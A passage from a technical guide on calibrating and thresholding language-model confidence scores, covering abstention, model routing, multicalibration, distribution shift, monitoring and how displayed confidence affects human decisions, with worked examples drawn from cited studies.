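The error rate among accepted answers isn't such a loss, since accepting one more correct answer lowers it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which an earlier method, which picks the loosest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data, misses its own target for this reason. Their alternative first certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then allows only a limited step beyond it. When the safe threshold has little margin, the step may be tiny.

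### Whether the score needs to be calibrated

These guarantees need only a score that ranks answers well. In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) go further and argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness, by which they mean competence at a decision. Their definition uses a class of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every combination of decision and outcome. A model is U-trustworthy if, for every function in the class, no other model can achieve a higher expected utility when each model uses its best threshold.

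Their central theorem concerns properly ranked classifiers, which order cases exactly as the true probabilities do and give equal scores to cases with equal probabilities. If the best decisions can be made with a threshold, every properly ranked classifier is U-trustworthy, however wrong its probabilities are. An ideal classifier, whose scores are the true probabilities, accepts every case with a probability above some level. A properly ranked classifier puts the cases in the same order, so some threshold on its scores accepts exactly the same cases.

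The simulation in *U-Trustworthy Models* compares three classifiers on 400 datasets of 15,000 cases. Each case has three random inputs, and the true probability of a positive outcome is

sigmoid(0.5X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃)

The ideal classifier uses this formula. The shifted classifier adds 1 inside the brackets, so its scores are all too high but in the right order. The calibrated classifier leaves out X₃. It is very nearly calibrated, because averaging over the missing input pulls the true probabilities only slightly towards 0.5. With the best threshold for each, the shifted classifier was about as useful as the ideal one, and the calibrated classifier was consistently worse. The calibrated classifier would have looked better than the shifted one on the usual measures, including the Brier score.

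The same is true in the running example. If the firm uses the constant forecast of 0.71, which is calibrated, it sends every answer to an employee, at a cost of 20,000. If it uses the miscalibrated raw scores and raises the threshold to 0.9, it selects the same 400 answers as it would with rescaled scores, and the cost is 18,000.

But the firm can only know that 0.9 works and 0.8 doesn't by checking how often answers with each score were right. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that the best way to decide from a score alone is to recalibrate it and apply the threshold that follows from the costs. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold on the raw scores gives identical decisions. Both methods need the same labelled data, because the right raw threshold is where the calibration curve crosses 0.80. Unlike moving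 the threshold, recalibration also works when the curve goes down in places.

They also show the loss from doing neither. For each answer on the wrong side of the threshold, miscalibration causes a loss equal to the distance between the answer's true accuracy and the threshold, multiplied in this example by L. The 250 answers at 0.85 have an accuracy of 0.70, which is 0.10 below the threshold, so the loss is 250 × 100 × 0.10 = 2,500, the difference between 20,500 and 18,000.

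Calibrated scores are more useful than raw scores when the cost of an error changes or a firm uses more than one system. If a wrong answer came to cost 200 instead of 100, a firm with calibrated scores would move its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. With raw scores, it would have to check past outcomes again to find the new threshold. It also couldn't use one threshold for two systems. The shifted classifier needs a threshold of 0.92 to accept the cases with a true probability above 0.80, and a classifier with a different shift would need another. The firm also couldn't choose between two drafts from different systems by picking the one with the higher raw score.

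Vashistha and Farahi accept part of this. They say their definition does not apply where people need an unbiased estimate of risk, and their theorems cover only yes-or-no outcomes. Another difficulty is that real classifiers never rank cases perfectly. For these, they recommend choosing the model with the highest AUROC, and they tested this by predicting which households own their home. A random forest had a higher AUROC than logistic regression, 0.797 against 0.788, and a higher utility at its best threshold, 0.744 against 0.739. The 0.005 gap in utility is barely larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.004. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so the model with the higher AUROC can still do worse at the one threshold a firm uses.

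The calibrated classifier in the simulation lost because it ignored an input, so it gave the same score to cases with different probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation among such cases grouping loss, and rescaling the scores cannot remove it. Suppose half of the top 400 answers concern deliveries and are right 95% of the time, and the other half concern refunds and are right 75% of the time. Together they are right 85% of the time, so the firm sends them all unchecked, at a cost of 6,000. Checking the refund answers would reduce the cost to 5,000.

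Vashistha and Farahi are therefore right that ranking is what matters for a static trust model with one system and one fixed set of costs, provided the firm sets the threshold from labelled outcomes. To derive the threshold from costs alone, using the formula at the start of this section, a firm needs calibrated scores.

### Letting a language model decide when to abstain

Another approach is to tell a language model the threshold t and let it decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026 that tests of language models should state the penalty for a wrong answer. In the version in *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then scores at least as well on average as abstaining when the chance of being right is at least t. A wrong answer loses 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

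Models are poor at following instructions to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not the number. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, they hardly took the threshold into account. Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, which did abstain more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

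The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B. One was a filter that used the model's P(True), rescaled using 500 labelled answers. Another was a selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer was correct. The scores in the table are averaged over thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85, with a correct answer earning 1 − t and a wrong one losing t.

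| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes, because it ranked answers better. Its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). At the 0.85 threshold, the filter accepted only two of 2,000 answers.

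The researchers fitted both methods on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Both scored lower there than a system that never answers. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall. When a reviewer corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Moon found a similar problem with an outside threshold on rescaled P(True). When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on another set of questions, it did worse at t = 0.75 than the prompt that offered "I abstain".

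### Routing to a larger model

Instead of an employee, the firm can send doubtful questions to a larger model. This is cheaper, but the larger model also makes mistakes. If it is right with probability q on questions like the one at hand, and using it costs R, the small model's answer is good enough when

p > q − R/L

What matters is how much better the larger model is on the questions that reach it, and hard questions tend to be hard for both. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turned this into a formula. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, the accuracy gained by using a score, averaged over all possible numbers, is

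a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models, and AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the small model's score predicts whether each model is right. Suppose the accuracies are 60% and 80%, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score doesn't predict the large model's mistakes at all, the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If it predicts them with an AUROC of 0.7, the gain falls to 4.0 points, because the firm is paying to send the large model questions that it also gets wrong.

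In Bouchard's tests with eight models and five sets of questions, the best pair of models was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested routing on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management system, with models extracting details such as the camera and lens. The large model cost 3.02 times as much as the small one. Kotte used isotonic regression to turn the small model's token probabilities into a chance of error, which cut the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and sent queries above a threshold to the large model. The paper reports an average cost per query of 2.08 times the small model's, 31% less than using the large model for everything, with a slightly lower accuracy score (0.91 against 0.932). A conformal method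 that used the same signal without rescaling cost 2.18 times as much as the small model. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the queries, so this small difference comes from where the thresholds fell, not a better ranking.

The 31% saving is also too high. For queries sent to the large model, the paper's formula counts only the large model's cost, although the small model has to answer first to produce the score. The reported cost implies that about 53% of queries were sent to the large model. If both models are counted for those queries, the average cost is 1 + 0.53 × 3.02, or about 2.6, and the saving is about 13%.

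Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, analyses when no threshold can make such an arrangement worthwhile. The cost side is easy to see. If the small model costs a fraction κ of the large one and the firm passes on a share e of the questions, routing saves money only when

κ + e < 1

For Kotte's models, κ is 0.33, so the total cost is 0.33 + 0.53 = 0.86. If the firm measured confidence by comparing two answers from the small model instead of reading its token probabilities, κ would double to 0.66. With the same share passed on, the total would be 1.19, so sending every query straight to the large model would be cheaper. On hardware the firm already owns, running the small model costs almost nothing extra, so repeated sampling becomes affordable.

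## Checking subgroups and changed conditions

A fixed threshold treats all answers with the same score alike, which is a mistake if accuracy at that score differs between types of questions or changes after launch.

### How errors cancel

Suppose the firm has 400 answers with a rescaled score of 0.8. Half of them concern deliveries, and 180 of those 200 are correct. The other 200 concern refunds, and 140 of those are correct. In total, 320 of the 400 answers (80%) are correct, so the point for 0.8 is on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. But the score is too low for deliveries (90% correct) and too high for refunds (70% correct).

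As in the example in the section on thresholds, rescaling can't separate answers that share a score. But a firm that knows about the two groups can save money by checking only the refund answers.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and a fifth of the answers are wrong, all because they confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict the errors.

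*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example in which confidence matched accuracy overall but not within subgroups. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security exam questions with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The groups are small, about 34 and 53 answers, but the 95% interval for the less accurate group's accuracy, 33% to 67%, is still below its average confidence of 75.6%.

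### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, as well as overall. For each group g and each score v,

P(correct | score = v, group = g) = v

The groups may overlap. For example, a Spanish message about a refund belongs to two of them. The firm can test for multicalibration and correct the scores as follows.

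1. List the groups before looking at the results.
2. In each group, compare accuracy with confidence at every score.
3. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons.
4. Find the combination of group and score with the largest error, and replace that score with the observed accuracy. This is called a patch.
5. Test all the groups again, and repeat until none fails.

Topic and language are sensible subgroups to check first. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language.

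With 20 groups and five scores, the firm makes 100 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about five would fail by chance even if the scores were perfect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/100 = 0.0005. For the 200 refund answers,

z = (0.80 − 0.70) / √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 3.5

The p-value is 0.0004, so the refund group narrowly fails the test. With 50 refund answers, z would be 1.8, which is too small to be statistically significant even in a single test. Reliably detecting a ten-point error takes about 140 labelled answers in a single test, and more than 300 when that test is one of 100.

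To choose a patch, the firm multiplies the squared error by the share of answers affected. The refund group makes up half of the 400 answers at 0.8, so the result is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Changing the group's confidence score to 0.7 lowers the Brier score of the 400 answers by exactly that amount, and changing the delivery group's to 0.9 lowers it by another 0.005.

The firm has to test again because a patch can make the scores for another group less accurate. Suppose 100 of the 400 messages are in Spanish, half about deliveries and half about refunds, and the answers to both kinds are right 80% of the time, so the original score of 0.8 was correct. After the two patches, the Spanish delivery answers have a score of 0.9 and the Spanish refund answers have a score of 0.7, so both are off by 0.1. Each patch lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends if the firm ignores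 errors below some minimum size. As with any rescaling, the firm should measure the final result on fresh data.

Fedorova and colleagues used this kind of patching to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Besides topics, they used groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim. Another language model read the reasoning and assigned the groups. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions.

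| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (one correction for all answers) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary rescaling produced most of the improvement. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by another 4.5% to 15.0%. A firm can do this only if it can read the model's reasoning.

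*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that some models had low error in every group without correction, which is a reason to test before correcting. Listing the groups is often the harder part. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies made little use of earlier methods partly because their engineers struggled to specify groups by hand. Their method searches for groups automatically, and Meta uses it in hundreds of production models.

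### Finding groups nobody listed

The firm may not know that its system confuses minutes with hours. In May 2026, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, proposed a way to find such errors without a list of groups. It starts with each answer's residual r, which is 1 or 0 for a correct or wrong answer, minus the confidence. A group with a negative average residual is overconfident. The method estimates the average residual around an input x as

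δ(x) = Σ K(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)) rᵢ / Σ K(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))

This is the moving average behind a smoothed reliability diagram, except that it averages over answers to similar inputs instead of answers with similar scores. A small neural network, φ, uses the language model's internal activity to determine which inputs count as similar. The researchers train φ to make the local averages as far from zero as possible. With that objective alone, it would isolate every answer, and chance variation would look like a pattern, so training also penalises neighbourhoods with too few answers.

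On artificial data with three known groups, the estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.95. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 open base models, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, on three sets of exam questions and one set of human preferences between two replies. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, they compared the overall calibration error with the error in the worse of two regions, one the method had marked as overconfident and one it had marked as underconfident. In 18 pairs, the worse region's error was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions held 41% of the test cases on average.

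A method that searches for bad regions will find some by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the training labels 20 times for each of six pairs and repeated the whole search. The real gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135, and all exceeded the average gap with shuffled labels. But for Qwen3-8B on the preference data, where the real gap was 0.135, shuffled labels gave an average gap of 0.063, so a gap of 0.06 does not always prove there is a hidden group.

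Correcting the confidence locally reduced the error in both kinds of region. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but were less consistent within the regions, and they often worsened the calibration of answers that were already well calibrated. The datasets contained between about 12,000 and 193,000 examples, far more than most firms will have labelled. The local method also requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't show what the answers in a region have in common, so someone has to read them to find out. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that choose between two answers, and corrects their confidence without a list of biases.

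### When the base rate changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases the firm tested its system on and the cases that arrive later. In one form, called label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the cases within each class look the same as before.

Suppose a classifier gives each message a probability of being urgent. In the test data, 200 of 1,000 messages were urgent, and the scores were perfectly calibrated. During a courier strike, 600 of 1,000 are urgent.

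| Score | Test: messages | Test: urgent | Strike: messages | Strike: urgent | Share urgent in strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 250 | 240 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 375 | 270 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 375 | 90 | 0.24 |

At every score, the number of urgent messages has tripled and the number of non-urgent messages has halved. Messages with a score of 0.30 are now urgent 72% of the time, and the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.27. The classifier ranks messages as well as it did before, so its AUROC is unchanged and does not show the loss of calibration.

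The correction multiplies the odds at every score by the same kind of factor as in the section on reliability diagrams:

(0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.2/0.8) = 6

A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 2.57, or a probability of 0.72. The same multiplication adds log 6, or 1.79, to the log-odds of every score, so Platt scaling would need only a new intercept.

The firm can even estimate the new base rate without labels. In the test data, 40% of urgent messages and 2.5% of the others scored 0.80. During the strike, 25% of all messages do. If π is the new share of urgent messages, then

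0.40π + 0.025(1 − π) = 0.25

which gives π = 0.6. A method called EM prior correction uses all the scores. It corrects them for a guessed base rate, takes their average as the next guess and repeats. Starting from 0.20, the guesses here are 0.33, 0.43 and 0.49, and they settle at 0.60.

All of this assumes that urgent messages look the way they used to. If the strike brings a new kind of urgent message that the classifier scores at 0.05, the estimate will be wrong. The assumption is also doubtful when the two classes are correct and incorrect answers, because accuracy usually falls when the questions themselves change.

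### When the inputs or the right answers change

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the system is as accurate as before on each kind. In the earlier example, answers with a confidence score of 0.8 were correct 90% of the time for deliveries and 70% for refunds. If refunds grow from half of these answers to 80%, accuracy at that score falls from 80% to 74%, for the same reason that the overall success rate fell when hard questions became more common.

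Separate scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would still be right, so multicalibration also protects against changes in the mix of the listed groups. A firm with a single score can instead reweight its old labelled answers to match the new mix, counting each delivery answer 0.4 times and each refund answer 1.6 times, and then refit the map. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that reweighting recovers the right result under covariate shift if the weights are exact. But reweighting can't correct for a kind of message missing from the old data.

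The right answers can change too. If the firm shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the same question gets the same draft with the same score, and the draft is now wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration in such cases without new labels. For example, two possible futures could have identical messages and scores, with 75% of the answers right in one and 25% in the other. Without new labels, a method would assign the same confidence in both, so it would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

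### How rescaling holds up under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty perform under distribution shift. Researchers still commonly cite it as evidence that calibration gets worse when the data change. It predates today's language models, but recent work on other systems is consistent with its findings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images made almost no difference under cloud cover, where the ECE was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it.

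The choice of calibration map also matters. In July 2026, Virdee compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four conditions within one dataset. Temperature scaling improved the Brier score slightly in all four, by 0.0002 to 0.0074. Isotonic regression made it worse in three, by 0.027 to 0.056, and improved it by 0.004 in the fourth. This reversal was not visible in an initial analysis that pooled the conditions. The evidence is limited because the paper doesn't describe the data or the conditions and gives no intervals for these differences. Still, the result fits the general pattern that more flexible maps overfit their calibration set more.

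Afrin and Shihab ran a larger test with 13 language models that judged whether answers were correct. They moved calibration maps between eight tasks, such as mathematics, summarisation and coding, in 1,176 combinations. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The comparison changes both the type of map and the data used to fit it, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement, and each task had only 40 questions. But the researchers also found that a drop in accuracy measured on the same labels was of little use for predicting whether an old map would fail, which suggests using the labels to refit the map instead.

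Dey and colleagues tested a way to refit the map without new labels. They trained a probe on old labelled answers, used it to predict whether new answers were correct, and fitted the map to those predictions. Across six shifts in difficulty, task or subject, this lowered the mean squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a map fitted to the old data. The method works when the probe's errors average out at each score, which the firm can't verify without labels.

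### New versions, prompts and settings

A company that rents out a language model may replace it with a new version behind the same interface. Even if the new version is more accurate, its scores may run higher or lower, in which case the old map and threshold no longer apply. The firm using the model should ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and keep a private set of labelled questions to rerun before any switch.

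Running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the answers that change between right and wrong carry information about the difference. Suppose that out of 300 questions, 30 go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points, and

z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

so chance is an unlikely explanation. The firm should also redraw the reliability diagram, since accuracy can stay the same while the scores move.

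A new prompt needs the same test, because the firm can't tell in advance whether the change will matter. Moon's experiments showed that adding a single line can greatly change how often a model abstains. Other changes are harmless. Afrin and Shihab reworded their judges' prompt twice without changing its meaning, and their conclusions about the calibration methods held.

Changing the sampling temperature affects some confidence scores more than others. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), agreement among repeated answers fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50% until the temperature passed about 1.6. Yang and colleagues also found that average accuracy barely depended on temperature for three models on three sets of questions. A threshold on stated confidence may therefore still work after a temperature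 change, unlike a threshold on agreement.

### Chains of agent steps

An agent that handles a refund may look up the order, read the policy, calculate the amount and send the payment. If a task takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A firm that approves every step scored 0.95 therefore completes far fewer than 95% of its tasks correctly. To complete 95% of tasks correctly, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

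Steps are seldom independent. If half the tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%, the average is 95% per step. But the chance of completing all ten steps is 90% for the easy tasks and 39% for the hard ones, or 65% overall. With the same 95% average, the overall success rate could range from 50%, if no task contains more than one failure, to 95%, if every task that fails does so at all ten steps.

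Step scores may also be wrong when steps are chained together. A firm that calibrates each step on clean inputs has not tested how the agent handles inputs containing its own earlier mistakes, which are a form of distribution shift. But the agent may also notice and repair a mistake, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the task. The firm can avoid guessing at these effects by labelling finished tasks as right or wrong and fitting a score for the whole task. Irreversible steps, such as sending a payment, still need their own thresholds.

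### A monitoring routine

For every answer, the firm should log:

- the input, its category and language, and the output
- the raw score, the rescaled score and the threshold in force
- the versions of the model, prompt and calibration map, and the sampling settings
- whether the answer went out unchecked, and any correction, with separate times for each
- the outcome, once someone has established it, and who did so

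Test settings are easy to record incorrectly. In the trial of *CRiDiT*, one session's log showed a threshold of zero throughout, and three others showed the value for a different scenario, so the researchers had to reconstruct which answers should have triggered a response.

The firm can track the daily share of answers above the threshold and the share in each category without labels, and a sudden jump in either is a reason to investigate. These shares can't show that the correct answers have changed, so the firm also has to label some of the replies it sent unchecked. It should pick these at random rather than rely on complaints, which come only from customers who notice a mistake and write in.

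Suppose the firm expects 85% of its unchecked answers to be right and labels 50 of them each week. It could suspend the threshold and check every answer whenever 14 or more of the 50 are wrong.

| True accuracy | Chance of suspension in a given week |
|---|---|
| 85% (as expected) | 1.3% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 65% | 88% |

The rule detects a collapse quickly and a moderate decline in about three weeks on average. It also has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. That is acceptable with the costs used so far, because needless checking raises the cost per answer from 15 to 20, while sending answers that are only 65% accurate costs 35 per answer.

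To decide when to refit, the firm can pool four weeks of labels. If the true accuracy is still 85%, the measured accuracy on 200 answers will usually be between 80% and 90%, and a result outside that range is a reason to refit. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% with 80% power takes about 90 labels, and detecting a fall to 80% takes about 340. If many messages repeat the same question, the firm should count distinct questions instead of answers. When the model version, prompt or company policy changes, the firm should run a test straight away and suspend the threshold until the results are in.

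Before adopting a new map, the firm should count how many recent answers would still pass the threshold, even if the map lowers the Brier score on fresh labels. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, refitting lowered Qwen's highest confidence score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted at a threshold of 0.90 fell from 73.0% to zero.

### Trust models that update during use

A monitored policy is still static between reviews, whereas a dynamic trust model adjusts after each outcome. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) presents an indicator that shows a team of one person and one AI system whose opinion to trust in each case. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of a case, then updates its estimates from the reward for that option. The indicator estimates the best decision and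 marks any opinion that differs from it as one not to trust.

The researchers replayed three existing datasets in which people had predicted the outcome of speed dates, judged whether defendants would break their release terms, or diagnosed growths in the colon. The reported 10 to 38% increase in rewards roughly matches the gain over always following the AI. In the main results, the gains over the teams' actual decisions were about 14 to 51%.

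Those figures are for the best of three algorithms on each dataset, and no algorithm was best on more than one. In one speed-dating condition, the teams got 1,537 of 2,400 predictions right, while the best bandit got about 2,263 and the worst got 960. The bandit also receives the details of each case, so some of the gain may come from its own predictions as a third forecaster. In the medical data, the 8,619 diagnoses cover 504 growths, so the algorithm may have recognised some growths whose outcomes it had already received.

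No one used the indicator while making a decision. It also assumes that every outcome is reported immediately and accurately, but the firm may hear about a wrong reply weeks later or never. T-Tech can keep adjusting its threshold because its operators accept or reject actions on the spot.

A dynamic model also needs a starting value. CRiDiT, a chatbot testbed from September 2026, keeps one estimate of how trustworthy the system is and another of how far the user trusts it, and responds when they differ by more than a threshold. The researchers set the system's starting value to 0.925, the underlying model's score on the MMLU benchmark. The 15 participants' starting values, taken from a questionnaire, were between 0.540 and 0.746. CRiDiT therefore classed all of them as trusting the system too little before the system had answered any questions. Its standard response to low trust is a message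 encouraging the user to rely on the system.

The fixed thresholds also didn't work as intended. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks so that the testbed would respond to them most often, but it responded to them least often (64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks) because the differences were smaller. The trial covered only 144 steps, and an observer entered the evidence about the system by hand. It shows how such a design can fail, but not how often users trust a chatbot too much or too little.

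The CRiDiT researchers now recommend starting from evidence about the task itself, or giving no verdict until there is enough of it. A firm that has only a benchmark score can limit how much that score counts. In the Beta model from the section on success rates, suppose the benchmark gives a starting value of 0.925. If that value counts as ten past cases, then after 12 correct answers in 20 real cases the estimate is (9.25 + 12)/30, or 71%. If it counts as 1,000 cases, the same 20 results leave the estimate at 92%. With a system that is right 60% of the time, the firm would then need about 5,500 outcomes to bring the estimate down to 65%.

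## Showing confidence to people

A threshold determines which drafts an employee sees, but not what the employee does with them. If the firm shows the confidence score beside each draft, employees can concentrate on the doubtful ones and approve the rest quickly. This helps only if they interpret the scores correctly and have knowledge the system lacks. In experiments since 2020, calibrated scores have often changed how people rely on a system without improving their decisions.

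### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an experiment on this question before language models were in wide use, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people alone, then chose between their own answer and a model's. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. Half the workers saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people, and the other half saw no confidence score.

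Without scores, workers used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With scores, they used it more when its confidence was above 80%, so the display improved trust calibration. This held even for workers who had to hand a case over without seeing the model's prediction. But workers' final decisions were no more accurate with scores than without them. In the later speed-dating study by Rechkemmer and Yin, scores did not reliably affect how often people switched to the model's answer.

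Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to overlapping errors. The model was right in 75% of cases and the workers in 65%, and the workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the model was confident, the workers usually agreed with it, so they had little reason to switch. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for them too, and they had no better answer.

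In the running example, 50 of the 100 answers scored 0.55 are correct. Suppose employees rightly distrust these answers and replace them all with their own. If the employees are right 45% of the time, the firm ends up with five fewer correct answers. If they can look up each order and are right 80% of the time, it ends up with 30 more.

The researchers also tried giving some workers an advantage by withholding marital status, the most useful fact, from the model and telling the workers so. This didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model or how accurate they were. A chart of how each fact affected the prediction didn't improve trust calibration either, though only nine people saw it. The main experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

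### Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities

Even a perfectly calibrated 90% may not affect people as a 90% chance should. Prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes this with a weighting curve:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for people in the United States. They inverted the curve to find the number that people would perceive as the calibrated probability. They approximated the inverse because it has no simple formula.

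| Calibrated probability | Weight people give it | Number to display (exact inverse) | Number to display (their approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The approximation is close for low probabilities but overshoots for high ones. It gives almost 1 for a 90% chance and slightly more than 1 for a 95% chance.

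In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's estimate that the borrower would repay. Participants saw the true outcome after each case. Different groups saw a neural network's raw scores, scores calibrated by isotonic regression, or either of these with the adjustment. A control group saw adjusted probabilities paired with random outcomes.

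Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between people's decisions and the model's predictions, possibly because the raw scores were already fairly well calibrated. Calibration lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and people answering on a five-point scale may not notice differences this small. Applying the adjustment to the calibrated scores raised the correlation significantly in both experiments, but for loans the correlation was not significantly higher than when the adjustment was applied to raw scores.

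People reported similar trust in every version of the model except the random one, which they trusted least. A firm that relied on a survey would therefore have missed the change in behaviour.

A higher correlation means that people followed the predictions more closely, not that they made better decisions. Some of the increase may also occur because the adjustment spreads the displayed numbers further apart, so the same amount of noise in people's ratings lowers the correlation less.

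### Whether an adjusted probability is honest

The argument for displaying 97% when the chance is 90% is that a message should be judged by what people understand from it. If people treat a stated 90% as 79%, showing them 90% leaves them with too low an estimate, which displaying 97% corrects.

But anyone who takes the adjusted number literally will expect 3 errors in 100 answers and get 10. The curve also describes an average. Nizri and colleagues note that γ varies between people, cultures and tasks, so one adjustment will be too strong for some users and too weak for others. The curve also shows how much weight people give a probability when they make a choice, which can differ from what they believe the probability to be. A couple who move their wedding indoors because of a 30% chance of rain may understand the forecast correctly but strongly want to avoid getting wet.

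A firm that labels the adjusted number "chance of being correct" is making a claim that its own records would show to be false. It can avoid this by displaying the calibrated number with a recommendation, such as "check before sending". The experiments did not test whether the adjustment still works when people know about it.

### Learning to correct the scores

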